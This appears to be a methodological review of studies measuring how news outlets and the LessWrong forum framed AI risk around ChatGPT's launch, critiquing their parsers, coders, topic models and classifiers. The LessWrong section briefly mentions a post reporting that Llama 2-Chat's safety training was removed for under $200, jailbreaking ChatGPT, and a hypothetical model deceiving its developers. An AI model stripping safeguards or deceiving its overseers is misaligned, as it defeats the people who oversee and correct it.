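A parser can recover some of the information a word list discards, including who is warning whom about what. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) used a parser trained on FrameNet, a database of English words and the situations they evoke. Each type of situation in FrameNet is called a semantic frame and has a list of roles. A semantic frame is much narrower than a frame in Entman's sense, since it describes what happens in a clause and does not need a cause, a moral judgment or a remedy.

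One of the paper's examples is the headline "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" The parser links "warning" to the *Warning* frame, then finds the words that fill the frame's roles. The *Speaker* is "artists" and the *Topic* is the use of AI-generated images. A lexicon would show only that the headline contained a negative word.

The corpus came from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without a paywall, among them the BBC, Fox News and *The Times of India*. It covers six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. In 5,846 articles, Ryazanov and colleagues found 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, and the parser identified 420,155 semantic frames in them. Coverage grew from an average of 132 articles a month before the launch to 842 after it. This is a little over a sixfold increase, although the paper's abstract describes it as tenfold.

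Across all topics, the *Statement* frame, which covers reported speech, grew from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent of the total. Such growth can make a lexicon's results misleading, although some of the new speakers were chatbots. References to images and other artworks fell, probably because AI image generators had been the big story of summer 2022.

To measure danger, the researchers hand-picked 19 semantic frames from those that occurred at least 100 times, after reading each frame's definition and a random sample of its sentences. The 19 include *Weapon*, *Theft*, *Killing* and *Catastrophe* as well as frames about risk. Their combined share of all semantic frames rose from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent.

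| Semantic frame | Occurrences before | Occurrences after | Share after, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Warning* | 37 | 845 | 3.0 |
| *Risky_situation* | 116 | 1,644 | 1.9 |
| *Being_at_risk* | 110 | 1,156 | 1.4 |
| *Predicament* | 98 | 452 | 0.6 |
| The other 15 | 500 | 4,049 | 1.1 |
| All 19 | 861 | 8,146 | 1.25 |

*Warning*, *Risky_situation* and *Being_at_risk* account for the whole increase. The combined share of the other 16 stayed almost exactly the same. News about AI contained more talk of risk and more people issuing warnings, but not proportionally more violence, crime or catastrophe.

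*Predicament* covers undesirable situations, and the word "problem" evoked it in 82 per cent of cases. Ryazanov and colleagues could not explain its decline. It may not belong among the danger frames, because AI filled one of its roles only 15 times, and articles about AI often mention problems that the technology is supposed to solve. Without *Predicament*, the share of danger frames rises by a third instead of a quarter.

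The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent after ChatGPT's launch, but much of that rise could come from articles discussing AI at greater length. Articles had about 73 semantic frames each after the launch, up from 62, which gave them more chances to include a danger frame. If danger frames were scattered at random, this increase alone would raise the share to about 43 per cent.

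The parser also makes mistakes. It often labelled "AI programs" as research programmes when the phrase referred to software. A more serious problem for a study of alarm is that "safe" evokes frames of risk, so a company's assurance that its chatbot is safe can count as danger. The parser also cannot distinguish AI that causes danger from AI that prevents it.

Ryazanov and colleagues therefore had two coders, a computer scientist and a social scientist, read 200 danger sentences from each period. Before the launch, one coder judged AI to be the source of danger in 35 per cent of the sentences, and the other in 31 per cent. Afterwards the figures were 64 and 67.5 per cent. Sentences in which AI helped against a danger became rarer. Agreement between the coders, measured by kappa, was 0.675 for the earlier sentences and 0.637 for the later ones, which is respectable for this kind of judgement.

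This is the paper's best evidence of a shift. Multiplying the share of danger frames by the share of those frames in which the coders blamed AI suggests that talk of AI as a danger became about two and a half times as common, relative to everything else in the sentences about AI. The parser's count alone suggested an increase of a quarter.

Broad or unspecified dangers account for more of the increase in sentences about danger from AI than crime and cheating do, although the researchers attribute much of the change to specific abuses such as fraud. One coder found 58 more of these sentences in the later sample than in the earlier one, and the other found 73 more. For the first coder, the increase included 30 sentences about broad or unspecified dangers, 10 about existential risk and 8 about crime and cheating. For the second, it included 29, 14 and 12 respectively. The number of articles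 that mentioned artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks) rose from 15 to 100, but their share of the total stayed at about 1.9 per cent.

It is harder to say whether ChatGPT caused the shift. The later half-year also included two public warnings about AI: a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and the one-sentence statement on extinction, published the day before the period ended. Comparing two half-years cannot separate the effects of these warnings from ChatGPT's, although they might have received much less attention without ChatGPT.

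The mix of outlets changed as well. Only about 1 per cent of Fox News's articles in the corpus date from before the launch, and the Indian sites had published very little by then. The paper pools all 18 sites, so some of the difference between the periods may come from differences between outlets. Comparing the two periods within each outlet would have been more convincing.

These findings are compatible with Paluch's thesis, which detected no general change in tone around ChatGPT's release. Paluch scored whole articles from the 30 days before and after the release, but many of the best-known warnings came four to six months later and might take up only a few sentences of an article.

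### Why studies of the press disagree

In *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, Garvey and Maskal (2020) scored news from 1956 to 2018 with Google's commercial sentiment tool to test the belief that hostile coverage caused public fears of AI. They found no support for the claim that coverage was negative. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), cited by Ryazanov and colleagues, found that sentiment grew gradually more negative during the 2010s. Korneeva and Salge found mostly positive language in *The New York Times*, with little change over forty years.

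Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 24,827 English-language articles about large language models for *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*. They discarded many false matches, partly because a search for Google's PaLM model also finds the word "palm". They classified the articles with a neural network that takes account of context, rather than with a lexicon. It labelled 66 per cent neutral and 28 per cent positive, which leaves about 6 per cent negative.

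| Study | Outlets | Period | Instrument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garvey and Maskal | *The New York Times*, plus a three-month sample of wider news | 1956–2018 | Google's sentiment tool | No negative bias |
| Korneeva and Salge | *The New York Times* | 1980–2020 | Computer-assisted content analysis | Mostly positive, little change |
| Nguyen and Hekman | *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired*, *Gizmodo* | 2010–2021 | Scores built from a list of sentiment words | Increasingly negative |
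| Xian and colleagues | 703 outlets worldwide | 2018–2023 | Classifier trained on tweets | Mostly neutral, then positive |
| Paluch | 14 American outlets | 2018–2024 | LIWC and a foresight lexicon | Tone slightly down, foresight slightly up |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 18 free news sites | 2022–2023 | FrameNet parser and two coders | More warnings and risk |

Much of the disagreement goes away when the tone of coverage is separated from changes in that tone. Garvey and Maskal asked whether coverage was negative, while Nguyen and Hekman asked, among other things, whether it was becoming more negative. A newspaper whose coverage moves from very positive to mildly positive is becoming more negative, even though its coverage is still positive.

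Some instruments produce scores that can reveal a decline but cannot show whether the press was on balance for or against AI. Paluch expressed each score relative to the average article in the corpus, so zero means "typical", not "neutral". Nguyen and Hekman's scores also average close to zero, with a spread of about one, which suggests a similar scale.

The period each data set covers also matters. A data set that begins in 1956 and ends in 2018 leaves out much of the later debate about regulation and everything after ChatGPT. In Nguyen and Hekman's sample, articles about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. Xian and colleagues found that articles on regulation and security had markedly lower sentiment than those on business. So average tone could fall because journalists wrote more about regulation, even if they described each subject as they had before. Paluch raises the same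 possibility about the thesis's own trend, and none of these studies rules it out.

The choice of outlets can affect how positive the coverage measures. In the corpus of Xian and colleagues, 3,076 items, about one in eight, come from PR Newswire and Business Wire. These wires mostly distribute companies' press releases, which rarely describe new products as dangerous. On a scale from −1 to 1, the group of American local and specialised outlets that contains these wires scored 0.15 higher than national newspapers. Nguyen and Hekman found the technology sites *Wired* and *Gizmodo* slightly more positive than the two newspapers.

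Tools trained on one kind of writing may also be less accurate on another. Xian and colleagues used a classifier trained on tweets, which was right 73.7 per cent of the time on a standard test of tweets. They report no such test for news articles, so the two-thirds rated neutral may well include restrained reports of something alarming. Garvey and Maskal used a commercial tool, and Ryazanov and colleagues object that such "black-box" methods make it hard to see what produced a score.

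Summaries of earlier work add some confusion. Ryazanov and colleagues write that Fast and Horvitz saw discussion become "much more optimistic" after 2010, but optimistic articles kept roughly the same lead over pessimistic ones for thirty years. Authors also set out to correct opposite beliefs about the press, though their findings could all be true of the same newspaper. Garvey and Maskal were answering people who thought the press was hostile to AI. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* responds to the idea that journalists hype AI by presenting a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from 2020 to 2023, and reports that coverage was more critical than people had assumed.

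*Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press before and after the launch of ChatGPT* has the subtitle "From concern to optimism", the reverse of what Ryazanov and colleagues found in English-language news. This difference may reflect how the press in different countries reacted rather than the methods used. The conflict over *The New York Times* is narrower. Korneeva and Salge found little change in its language over forty years, while Nguyen and Hekman found a decline over eleven years across four outlets, including the *Times*. A modest fall in tone late in the period could be almost invisible in the longer series.

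## Trained coders and a topic model read the same newspaper articles

The newspaper studies described so far used different newspapers, years and methods, so it is hard to tell why their results differ. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) used both trained coders and a topic model on the same newspapers. Progress was the most common frame in both analyses, but articles using it were mostly favourable to AI in the coders' analysis and mostly unfavourable in the topic model's.

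The researchers chose a quality newspaper and a tabloid from each of four countries: *The Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post* from the United States, *The Guardian* and *The Sun* from Britain, *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and *Bild* from Germany, and *Tages-Anzeiger* and *Blick* from Switzerland. They searched the print editions from 14 November 2020 to 17 November 2022, 13 days before ChatGPT's launch. They found 2,594 articles containing "artificial intelligence" or its German equivalents. They did not search for the abbreviations "AI" and "KI" because these also matched unrelated text, such as authors' initials.

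### Eleven coders and six frames

Eleven coders attended two training sessions, with practice coding after each, and the researchers slightly adjusted the codebook during this period. The researchers then measured agreement between the coders in a third round of test coding. The coders looked for every interpretation of AI in an article, recorded who offered it, and assigned it to one of six frames. The researchers excluded articles with no interpretation, such as event tips that mentioned AI in passing. This left 1,588 articles with 6,841 coded frames, about four per article.

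| Frame | Position for AI | Position against AI | Times coded | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Practical help with everyday problems | Misuse and concrete harm | 2,632 | 78% |
| Scientific and technical uncertainty | None | None | 1,182 | – |
| Boon and bane | A breakthrough that solves all kinds of problems | Loss of control, the downfall of humanity | 1,079 | 74% |
| Economic consequences | Growth and efficiency | Lost jobs, dependence on other countries | 966 | 79% |
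| Ethics and morality | None | None | 588 | – |
| Public accountability | None | None | 301 | – |
| Other | None | None | 93 | – |

Of the frames that had a position, 77 per cent were favourable. The apocalyptic side of "boon and bane" made up 4 per cent of all frames.

The favourable result depends partly on how the codebook treats the uncertainty frame, which covers reports that AI is flawed, limited or poorly understood. The researchers classed this frame as neither favourable nor unfavourable because they considered such reports ambivalent. Many readers would see an article about a chatbot that doesn't work as unfavourable to AI. If all 1,182 uses of this frame counted against AI, the favourable share would fall from 77 to 62 per cent.

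In a test on 110 articles, agreement between coders was 0.70 for frames and 0.72 for speakers, measured with a version of kappa that assumes coders who guess choose every label equally often. With seven to ten labels, a score of 0.70 means that coders chose the same label about three times in four. The study does not separately report how often coders agreed on whether an article contained a frame at all, although that decision removed 39 per cent of the articles.

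Some of the published percentages don't match the counts. Zai and colleagues put the progress frame at 35.5 per cent, but 2,632 out of 6,841 is 38.5 per cent. Their shares for uncertainty and economic consequences are too low by about the same proportion, as if they had divided by roughly 7,400 frames instead of 6,841. This hardly affects the ranking. It matters more that they wrongly call ethics the rarest of the six frames and urge journalists to quote more people who can speak about it. Coders recorded public accountability, which includes calls for regulation, only about half as often as ethics.

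### How the topic model works

The automated analysis began with a table of word counts, with a row for each article and a column for each word. The table did not record word order. The researchers then applied a "reversed joint sentiment-topic model", which Pipal (2024) explains in detail in *Blueprints and fingerprints*, a thesis on politicians' emotional language.

The model treats each word of an article as the result of three random choices. The first picks a topic from the article's mixture of topics. The second picks a sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) from the mixture that goes with that topic in that article. The third picks a word from the vocabulary for that combination of topic and sentiment. The probability of finding word w in article d is therefore:

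P(w in d) = Σ over topics z and sentiments s of θ(d,z) × π(d,z,s) × φ(z,s,w)

Here θ is the share of the article devoted to the topic, π is the share of that topic's words in the article that carry the sentiment, and φ is how common the word is in the vocabulary for that topic and sentiment. If policing takes up 20 per cent of an article, half of that is negative, and "suspect" makes up 4 per cent of the negative policing vocabulary, then the expected frequency of "suspect" from negative policing alone is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.004, or four occurrences in every thousand words.

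Journalists don't write articles this way, but assuming they do lets a program infer the topics from the words. The program assigns every word in the corpus to a topic and a sentiment, using a lexicon as a guide to which words are positive or negative. It then revises the assignments one at a time. A word is more likely to move to a topic that is already common in its article, and to a combination of topic and sentiment that the same word is often assigned to elsewhere. Pipal recommends at least 1,000 rounds of revision. By the end, words that tend to occur in the same articles are mostly assigned to the same topics.

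Unlike a lexicon, this model can give a word different sentiments in different topics. When Pipal ran it on speeches in the British parliament, "love" was positive in every topic except one about crime and suffering, in which members spoke of people who had lost their "loved ones".

Zai and colleagues set the topic model to produce 100 topics. Two of them independently used each topic's 15 most representative words to match it to a frame and, where the frame had positions, to a position for or against AI. For example, they assigned a topic with the words "firm", "investor", "boom", "venture" and "nvidia" to economic optimism, and the topic's very positive average sentiment supported the choice. Agreement between the two researchers was 0.83.

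### Why the model found more criticism

The model estimated that progress accounted for 29.6 per cent of the coverage, while the coders' figure was 35.5 per cent. The two figures were 16.7 and 13.1 per cent for economic consequences, and 8.3 and 16 per cent for uncertainty. In both the progress and the economic frames, the model found more unfavourable positions than favourable ones, and the coders found the reverse.

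Both methods rank progress first, but this is only modest support for the ranking. The coders' percentage is a share of the interpretations they marked, while the model's is an average over whole articles. The progress frame is also very broad. It includes everyday benefits, misuse and most kinds of concrete harm, so it would probably come first under many methods.

Zai and colleagues say the positions differ because the model relies on combinations of words and does not account for their context. Their labelling method suggests a more specific cause. They gave each topic one position for the whole corpus, so every article that used its vocabulary apparently counted towards that position. Suppose a topic's main words are "fraud", "hacker", "password" and "attack". Anyone who saw only that list would label the topic as misuse. A report about a bank that uses AI to catch fraudsters contains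 the same words, but a coder who read it would mark it as favourable. The model can estimate a topic's sentiment separately for each article, but a single label per topic does not use those estimates.

The sentiment scores the researchers used to check their labels may have added to the problem. Like Paluch's tone scores, they were relative to the average, so a topic that scored below zero was not necessarily negative.

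Language could also have interfered. Half the newspapers were in German and half in English, and the study does not mention translating any of them. Without translation, the topic model would mostly put German and English words in separate topics, even when they described the same thing.

Dividing the corpus into 100 topics leaves little text for each. The average topic takes up 1 per cent of an article, or six words in an article of 600. Pipal found that sentiment estimates made sense when a topic filled at least 5 per cent of a text. Pipal also advises running a model several times, because the results vary from run to run.

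The method has had limited success even at the task it was designed for. Pipal compared a closely related model, which estimates sentiment before topic, with people's ratings of 200 speeches from each of the British, German and Dutch parliaments. The correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.52, compared with 0.26 to 0.48 for lexicons alone. *JST and rJST joint estimation of sentiment and topics in textual data* (2025), the published version of this research, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 outperformed both kinds of topic model. The poor match in the newspaper study is therefore evidence against this procedure, but not against automated coding in general.

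### Counting names and counting speakers

The two methods differed even more on who was speaking. The coders recorded a speaker for each frame. For the automated count, the researchers used named-entity recognition, in which a program picks out the names of people, organisations and places. They kept names that were the grammatical subject of a sentence and sorted them by hand into types, such as politicians or scientists. The program then counted how often those names appeared in each article.

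| Speaker | Coders | Automated | Coders, without journalists | Automated, without journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% | – | – |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% | 36% | 22% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% | 31% | 24% |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% | 9% | 38% |

An invented article might read: "The president met chip manufacturers in Ohio on Tuesday. Artificial intelligence could transform the region's economy." A coder would credit the optimism to the journalist. If the first sentence gave the president's name, the software would count a politician, even though the president says nothing about AI here. It would miss the journalist, because journalists rarely name themselves in their articles.

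Zai and colleagues mention both problems, and the last two columns of the table help to separate them. Missing bylines explain only part of the disagreement, because the methods still differ when journalists are left out. Politicians then make up 9 per cent of the remaining speakers according to the coders and 38 per cent according to the software. Most of that gap probably comes from politicians whom the articles mention without reporting their views on AI. The choice of method could reverse a study's conclusion. Zai and colleagues infer from the coders' figure that politics was not yet strongly engaged with AI, but a researcher with only the automated count would have concluded that politicians led the debate.

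The study reports no significant difference between the two distributions of speakers, with a chi-square of 56.2, 7 degrees of freedom and p = 0.22. These three values cannot all be correct. The chi-square statistic grows as the observed counts depart from those expected if the method made no difference. With 7 degrees of freedom, anything above about 14 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and 56.2 gives a p-value of about one in a billion. A p-value of 0.22 would fit 49 degrees of freedom, the number for a table of eight rows and eight columns, but comparing eight types of speaker across two methods needs a table of eight rows and two columns, which has 7 degrees of freedom.

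The sample size is also wrong, because 6,841 is the number of frames from the manual coding alone. If the automated count were about as large, the differences in the table would produce a chi-square in the thousands. The researchers treat the difference as real in their discussion, so the mistake does not affect their argument, but a reader who skimmed the results could conclude that the methods agreed.

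Only the manual coding can show each speaker's position. When business people used the "boon and bane" frame, they took the hopeful side 87 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for civil society (citizens, interest groups and non-scientist experts). The study describes civil society as more apocalyptic than euphoric, but its table lists 64 euphoric statements from this group and 51 apocalyptic ones.

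### Other newspapers and other codebooks

Trained coders can distinguish people who are speaking in an article from people who are only mentioned, but their results still depend on the codebook and the choice of newspapers. For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had three graduate students code 208 articles about AI from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, published between July 2021 and June 2022, within the period that Zai and colleagues studied. Agreement between the coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was generally above 0.80. Benefits predominated in 46 per cent of the articles and costs in 37 per cent, a much narrower gap than in the four-country study, where favourable frames outnumbered unfavourable ones by more than three to one.

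Part of the difference comes from how the codebooks treat technical failings. Vicsek and colleagues counted AI's shortcomings as a cost, and 53 per cent of the articles mentioned them. Zai and colleagues put such remarks in a frame without a position.

Even the narrow lead for benefits depends on one newspaper, the *Journal*, which supplied 100 of the 208 articles. Benefits predominated in 58 per cent of its articles and costs in 27 per cent. Costs led in the other two newspapers, by 50 to 29 per cent in the *Post* and 43 to 38 per cent in the *Times*. If each newspaper had equal weight, benefits would lead by only 42 to 40 per cent. The *Journal* is also one of the eight newspapers in the four-country study, which does not report results by newspaper, so readers cannot tell how much it contributed to the favourable result there.

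Vicsek and colleagues mainly asked whether the press was hyping AI. They define hype as grandiose language combined with rising coverage, and found little of either. Few articles made extravagant promises, more dwelt on disappointment, and coverage had fallen since 2019. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and just five mentioned massive job losses. Several urged readers to lower their expectations, months before ChatGPT appeared. Coding the articles cannot show whether the journalists' scepticism was justified, and the pace of progress since then suggests that many of them underestimated the technology.

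An article's framing was strongly associated with whom it quoted. Benefits predominated in 71 per cent of the articles whose only sources had a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12 per cent of those that quoted no such source. Vicsek and colleagues write that sources influence framing, but the framing could also influence which sources a reporter chooses. A reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the developer, and one investigating biased software may start with the people it harmed.

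Costs predominated in 63 per cent of the articles that quoted politicians or officials, although Zai and colleagues found politicians mostly favourable to AI. The results are compatible because the first covers whole articles and the second covers only what the politicians themselves said. Zai and colleagues also recorded calls for regulation under public accountability, a category that counts as neither for nor against AI.

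An earlier study, *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019), covered 399 articles from five newspapers between 2009 and September 2018. It coded each article's subject separately from its frame. The share of articles with ethics as a subject rose from 8.1 per cent in 2017 to 26.8 per cent in 2018, too large a rise to be chance in samples of more than 100 articles a year. The balance between benefits and risks is less clear because the study's figures are inconsistent. It reports benefits in 52.9 per cent of articles and risks in 47.6 per cent, but its breakdown of the same articles gives 195 with benefits and 188 with risks, or 49 and 47 per cent.

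Chuan and colleagues report that the number of negative articles rose as the total rose. Later papers cite the study as evidence that coverage grew more negative, and Zai and colleagues describe a growing proportion of negative articles instead of a growing number. The proportion may well have grown, since articles before 2015 were mostly positive or mixed, but there were very few of them, with only four in the 2009 sample.

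A similar problem affects *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), a study of Swedish opinion pieces. The researchers found 318 pieces from between 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three of the researchers, an economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist, judged whether each piece argued mainly about a short-term risk, such as biased facial recognition, or a long-term one, such as human extinction. They classed 31 pieces as short-term and 11 as long-term, and found no central argument about risk in the other 32.

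Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that emphasis on short-term risks increased after ChatGPT's release. They base this on a chart of cumulative totals, in which the line for short-term risks steepens most after the release. But such totals rise faster whenever newspapers publish more about AI, so the chart does not show whether short-term risks took up a larger share of the debate.

The researchers divided the pieces among themselves, and the paper reports no measure of agreement. They argue that having three coders should make the results more valid, but checking whether coders agree requires at least two of them to classify the same piece. The boundary between short-term and long-term risk needs such a check, because the codebook leaves it to the coder's overall judgement. One of the coders had co-written two of the pieces, including "Skrämsel om AI döljer de verkliga problemen" ("Scaremongering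 about AI hides the real problems"), so the other coders classified those two.

With so few texts, individual writers can shape the result. A single mathematician wrote four of the 11 pieces that made long-term risk their main argument. No computer scientist or politician wrote any of the 11.

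## A similarity classifier sorts AI risk posts on the forum LessWrong

Bruinsma and colleagues read Swedish opinion pieces and classified each as mainly about short-term or long-term AI risk. Another group of researchers used a program to make a similar distinction between posts on LessWrong, an online forum founded by the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Forum members were debating whether AI might wipe out humanity long before ChatGPT was released, and the researchers wanted to know whether the release changed which dangers members wrote about.

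### Learning from labels or comparing with examples

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, tested a classifier that detects which of 19 human values, such as security or achievement, a sentence appeals to. It was trained on 44,758 sentences from news and party manifestos that experts had labelled. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the differences between its predicted labels and the experts' labels. The classifier can then give a new sentence a probability for each value, and a cut-off turns each probability into a yes or a no.

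The classifier found 39 per cent too few mentions of values with the usual cut-off of 0.5, and 28 per cent too many with the cut-off that gave the best F1. Yeste and Rosso came within 1 per cent of the true total by choosing cut-offs at which the classifier assigned each label as often as the experts did. F1 was practically unchanged, so a good F1 score does not guarantee an accurate count.

To build a similarity classifier, a researcher writes a few example sentences for each category instead of labelling a training set. A program then turns the examples and the new texts into embeddings. The LessWrong researchers used a free program called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which represents a passage as 384 numbers. *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions* (2022) points out that the individual numbers have no meaning a person could check, so researchers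 have to test whether the embeddings capture what they want to measure.

The usual way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds the results. The bottom line treats the two lists as arrows in space and multiplies their lengths. For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top line is 12 + 12 = 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.

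In *Quantifying Cultural-Psychological Constructs in Four Centuries of Ottoman Court Registers*, Mutaf, Ylandilolu and Atari (2026) used the same idea to look for individualism, collectivism and honour in 54,670 records from Istanbul courts. They translated items from modern psychological questionnaires into Ottoman Turkish, then wrote five sentences that agreed with each item and five that opposed it. They also adapted the embedding program to the language of the courts. The scores still matched experts' judgments better for some of the three concepts than for others.

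Similarity to an example is a poor guide to whether the writer agrees with it. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two sentences about research funding that differ by two words and have a similarity of 0.96. When one is negated, the similarity rises to 0.98. A post arguing that AI will not kill everyone could therefore score as very similar to an example saying that it will. The classifier in the LessWrong study thus measures which risks people discuss, not whether they believe in them.

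### Abstract and tangible risk

The researchers collected posts tagged "ai-risk" and "alignment" (the problem of making AI systems pursue goals compatible with human values) from 30 November 2021 to 30 November 2023, and had 884 after cleaning. They read 20 popular posts and comments, then studied six more posts closely, and concluded that members discussed risk in two ways. In posts about "abstract" risk, members argue philosophically about a future AI that nobody can control. In posts about "tangible" risk, they use evidence about present systems and worry that people will misuse them. One tangible post reports that its writers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat, a Meta language model, for less than $200.

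These definitions combine the source of the danger, its timing and the style of argument, which do not always go together. For example, a post might report an experiment in which a present-day model deceived its developers. The evidence would be tangible, but the worry would be about losing control of AI. Other posts tagged "alignment" might describe a technical method without discussing any particular danger. The classifier had to label every post either abstract or tangible, although the researchers found that many posts mixed the two.

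For each category they wrote 32 example sentences. An abstract one imagines nanobots taking apart all the matter on Earth to make paperclips, a variation on a well-known thought experiment about an AI with a badly chosen goal. A tangible one says that people can "jailbreak" ChatGPT, meaning trick it into ignoring its safety rules. Each post then received a score for each category:

score = 0.7 × highest similarity to any example + 0.3 × average similarity to all 32

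Each post got the label of the category with the higher score. Suppose a post's highest similarity to any tangible example is 0.50 and its average similarity to them is 0.20, while the same figures for the abstract examples are 0.42 and 0.30. Its tangible score is (0.7 × 0.50) + (0.3 × 0.20) = 0.41, and its abstract score is (0.7 × 0.42) + (0.3 × 0.30) = 0.384. The post is labeled tangible because of one close match, although on average it is more similar to the abstract examples.

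The other methods the researchers tried worked less well than the similarity classifier. A word list left 60 per cent of posts unclassified, and FLAN-T5, an older language model, got most of its test posts wrong. The researchers expected newer language models to do much better but did not have the hardware to run one.

Comparing long posts with single sentences is a questionable use of this method. *Neural text embeddings in psychological research* recommends the questionnaire version of the method for texts that are fairly similar in content to the questionnaire, such as answers to an experimenter's question. Some LessWrong posts are more than 20 pages long. The researchers split posts longer than 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) into sections and averaged the sections' scores, so a paragraph about misuse in a long post would have little effect on the post's score.

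The researchers may also have got the length limit wrong. In *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, a user, luciancap001, asked why this embedding program had two limits. Tom Aarsen, of the group that maintains the program, answered that it cuts passages off at 256 tokens because longer ones had performed worse in tests. With its standard settings, the program would have ignored the second half of every full-length section, and overriding the limit would have produced poorer embeddings.

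### A shift towards tangible risk

The classifier labelled 28.5 per cent of posts as tangible in the year before ChatGPT's release and 39.5 per cent in the year after, a difference unlikely to arise by chance in a sample this size. If the second year was the busier one, the study's test statistic fits a corpus of about 280 posts from the first year and 600 from the second. The number of posts labelled abstract would then have risen from about 200 to 365, even though their share fell. Members would have been writing more about both uncontrollable AI and misuse, with posts about misuse increasing faster.

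The researchers also subtracted each post's abstract score from its tangible score, which avoids forcing mixed posts into one category. Among posts with a winning score of at least 0.35, the average difference moved towards tangible risk by 0.41 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release. The researchers call this a medium-to-large effect, but it is between small and medium by the usual benchmarks (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). If the scores follow a bell curve, a random post from the second year would lean more towards tangible risk than a random post from the first about 61 per cent of the time.

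After OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023, the shift was 0.29 standard deviations. This smaller shift may partly reflect the earlier one, because ChatGPT was less than four months old and any longer comparison period before GPT-4 would include posts from before ChatGPT. The GPT-4 shift was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only posts with winning scores of 0.45 or more.

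The researchers describe the 0.35 limit as a correction for errors, but the evidence for this is weak. The limit discards 45 per cent of the posts, and the support for it is that three of the six misclassified posts in the validation sample had winning scores below 0.25. A high winning score also doesn't mean that the choice was clear. The limit keeps a post with scores of 0.45 and 0.44 but drops one with 0.30 and 0.10. The researchers cite the agreement between their different measures as a sign of robustness, but all of the measures start from the same similarity scores and would share any bias in them.

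In a chart of monthly averages, the shift towards tangible risk seems to begin before ChatGPT's release. The researchers attribute this to monthly averaging. They may be right if the apparent early rise is just the line joining November's average to December's. But ChatGPT came out on the last day of November, so a high November average would mean that the shift began before the release.

The researchers also asked whether LessWrong had split into two camps, and reported that 94 per cent of authors had written about both kinds of risk. This cannot be a share of all the authors, because the original collection had 454 authors and at most 349 of the 884 posts (39.5 per cent) had the tangible label. Even if each tangible post had a different author, only about three quarters of the authors could have written both kinds. The figure may cover only authors with several posts.

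Labelling errors would also make some authors appear to write about both kinds of risk when they wrote about only one. If the classifier mislabels 15 per cent of posts, someone who wrote six posts, all about abstract risk, has a 62 per cent chance of getting at least one tangible label. The overlap fell to 2.3 per cent among the posts with the highest scores, but this is weak evidence that the authors form two separate groups, because an author with only one post left cannot appear in both categories. Most regular authors plausibly wrote about both risks, but the data do not establish how many did.

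### What forty posts can show

To check the classifier, three of the researchers separately labelled 40 posts and then agreed on a final label for each. The classifier matched 34 of the 40, an accuracy of 85 per cent. With so few posts, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 71 to 93 per cent. The classifier labelled nearly two thirds of posts abstract. If that is roughly the true share, a program that called every post abstract would be almost as accurate as the lower end of that interval.

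The researchers note that 85 per cent is higher than the 80.1 per cent agreement between pairs of coders, and take this as a sign that the classifier is robust. But the first figure measures agreement with a final label and the second measures agreement between individuals, so the two are not comparable. With two possible labels, average agreement of 80 per cent means that all three coders agreed on about 28 of the 40 posts and split two to one on the other 12. If the final label followed the majority, the average coder matched it on 36 posts, or 90 per cent, which is slightly better than the classifier did.

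Mutaf and colleagues checked their scores against 440 court records, chosen to cover different courts and decades. Their annotators found honour in only 31 of the records, so missing three of those would lower recall by about 10 percentage points.

### Correcting a share for known errors

If a classifier's error rates are known, a researcher can work backwards from the share it reports to the true share. Let θ be the true share of tangible posts, q₁ the proportion of tangible posts that the classifier labels correctly, and q₀ the proportion of abstract posts that it labels correctly. It reports a post as tangible either because the post is tangible and the classifier recognises it, or because the post is abstract and the classifier gets it wrong. The reported share, p, is therefore:

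p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Solving this equation for θ gives:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and it is familiar from medical screening. The LessWrong study reports only one overall accuracy, so any correction has to assume how the errors divide between the two categories. If accuracy is 85 per cent for both categories, the true share is (0.285 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.70, or 19 per cent, before ChatGPT and (0.395 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.70, or 35 per cent, afterwards. The true shift would then be about 16 percentage points instead of 11.

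The correction enlarges the shift because errors at constant rates shrink a true difference. They multiply it by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.70 here.

The corrected figures depend heavily on an accuracy that the study could not measure precisely:

| Accuracy in both categories | Tangible before ChatGPT | Tangible after ChatGPT | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | −1% | 25% | 26 points |
| 85% | 19% | 35% | 16 points |
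| 93% | 25% | 38% | 13 points |

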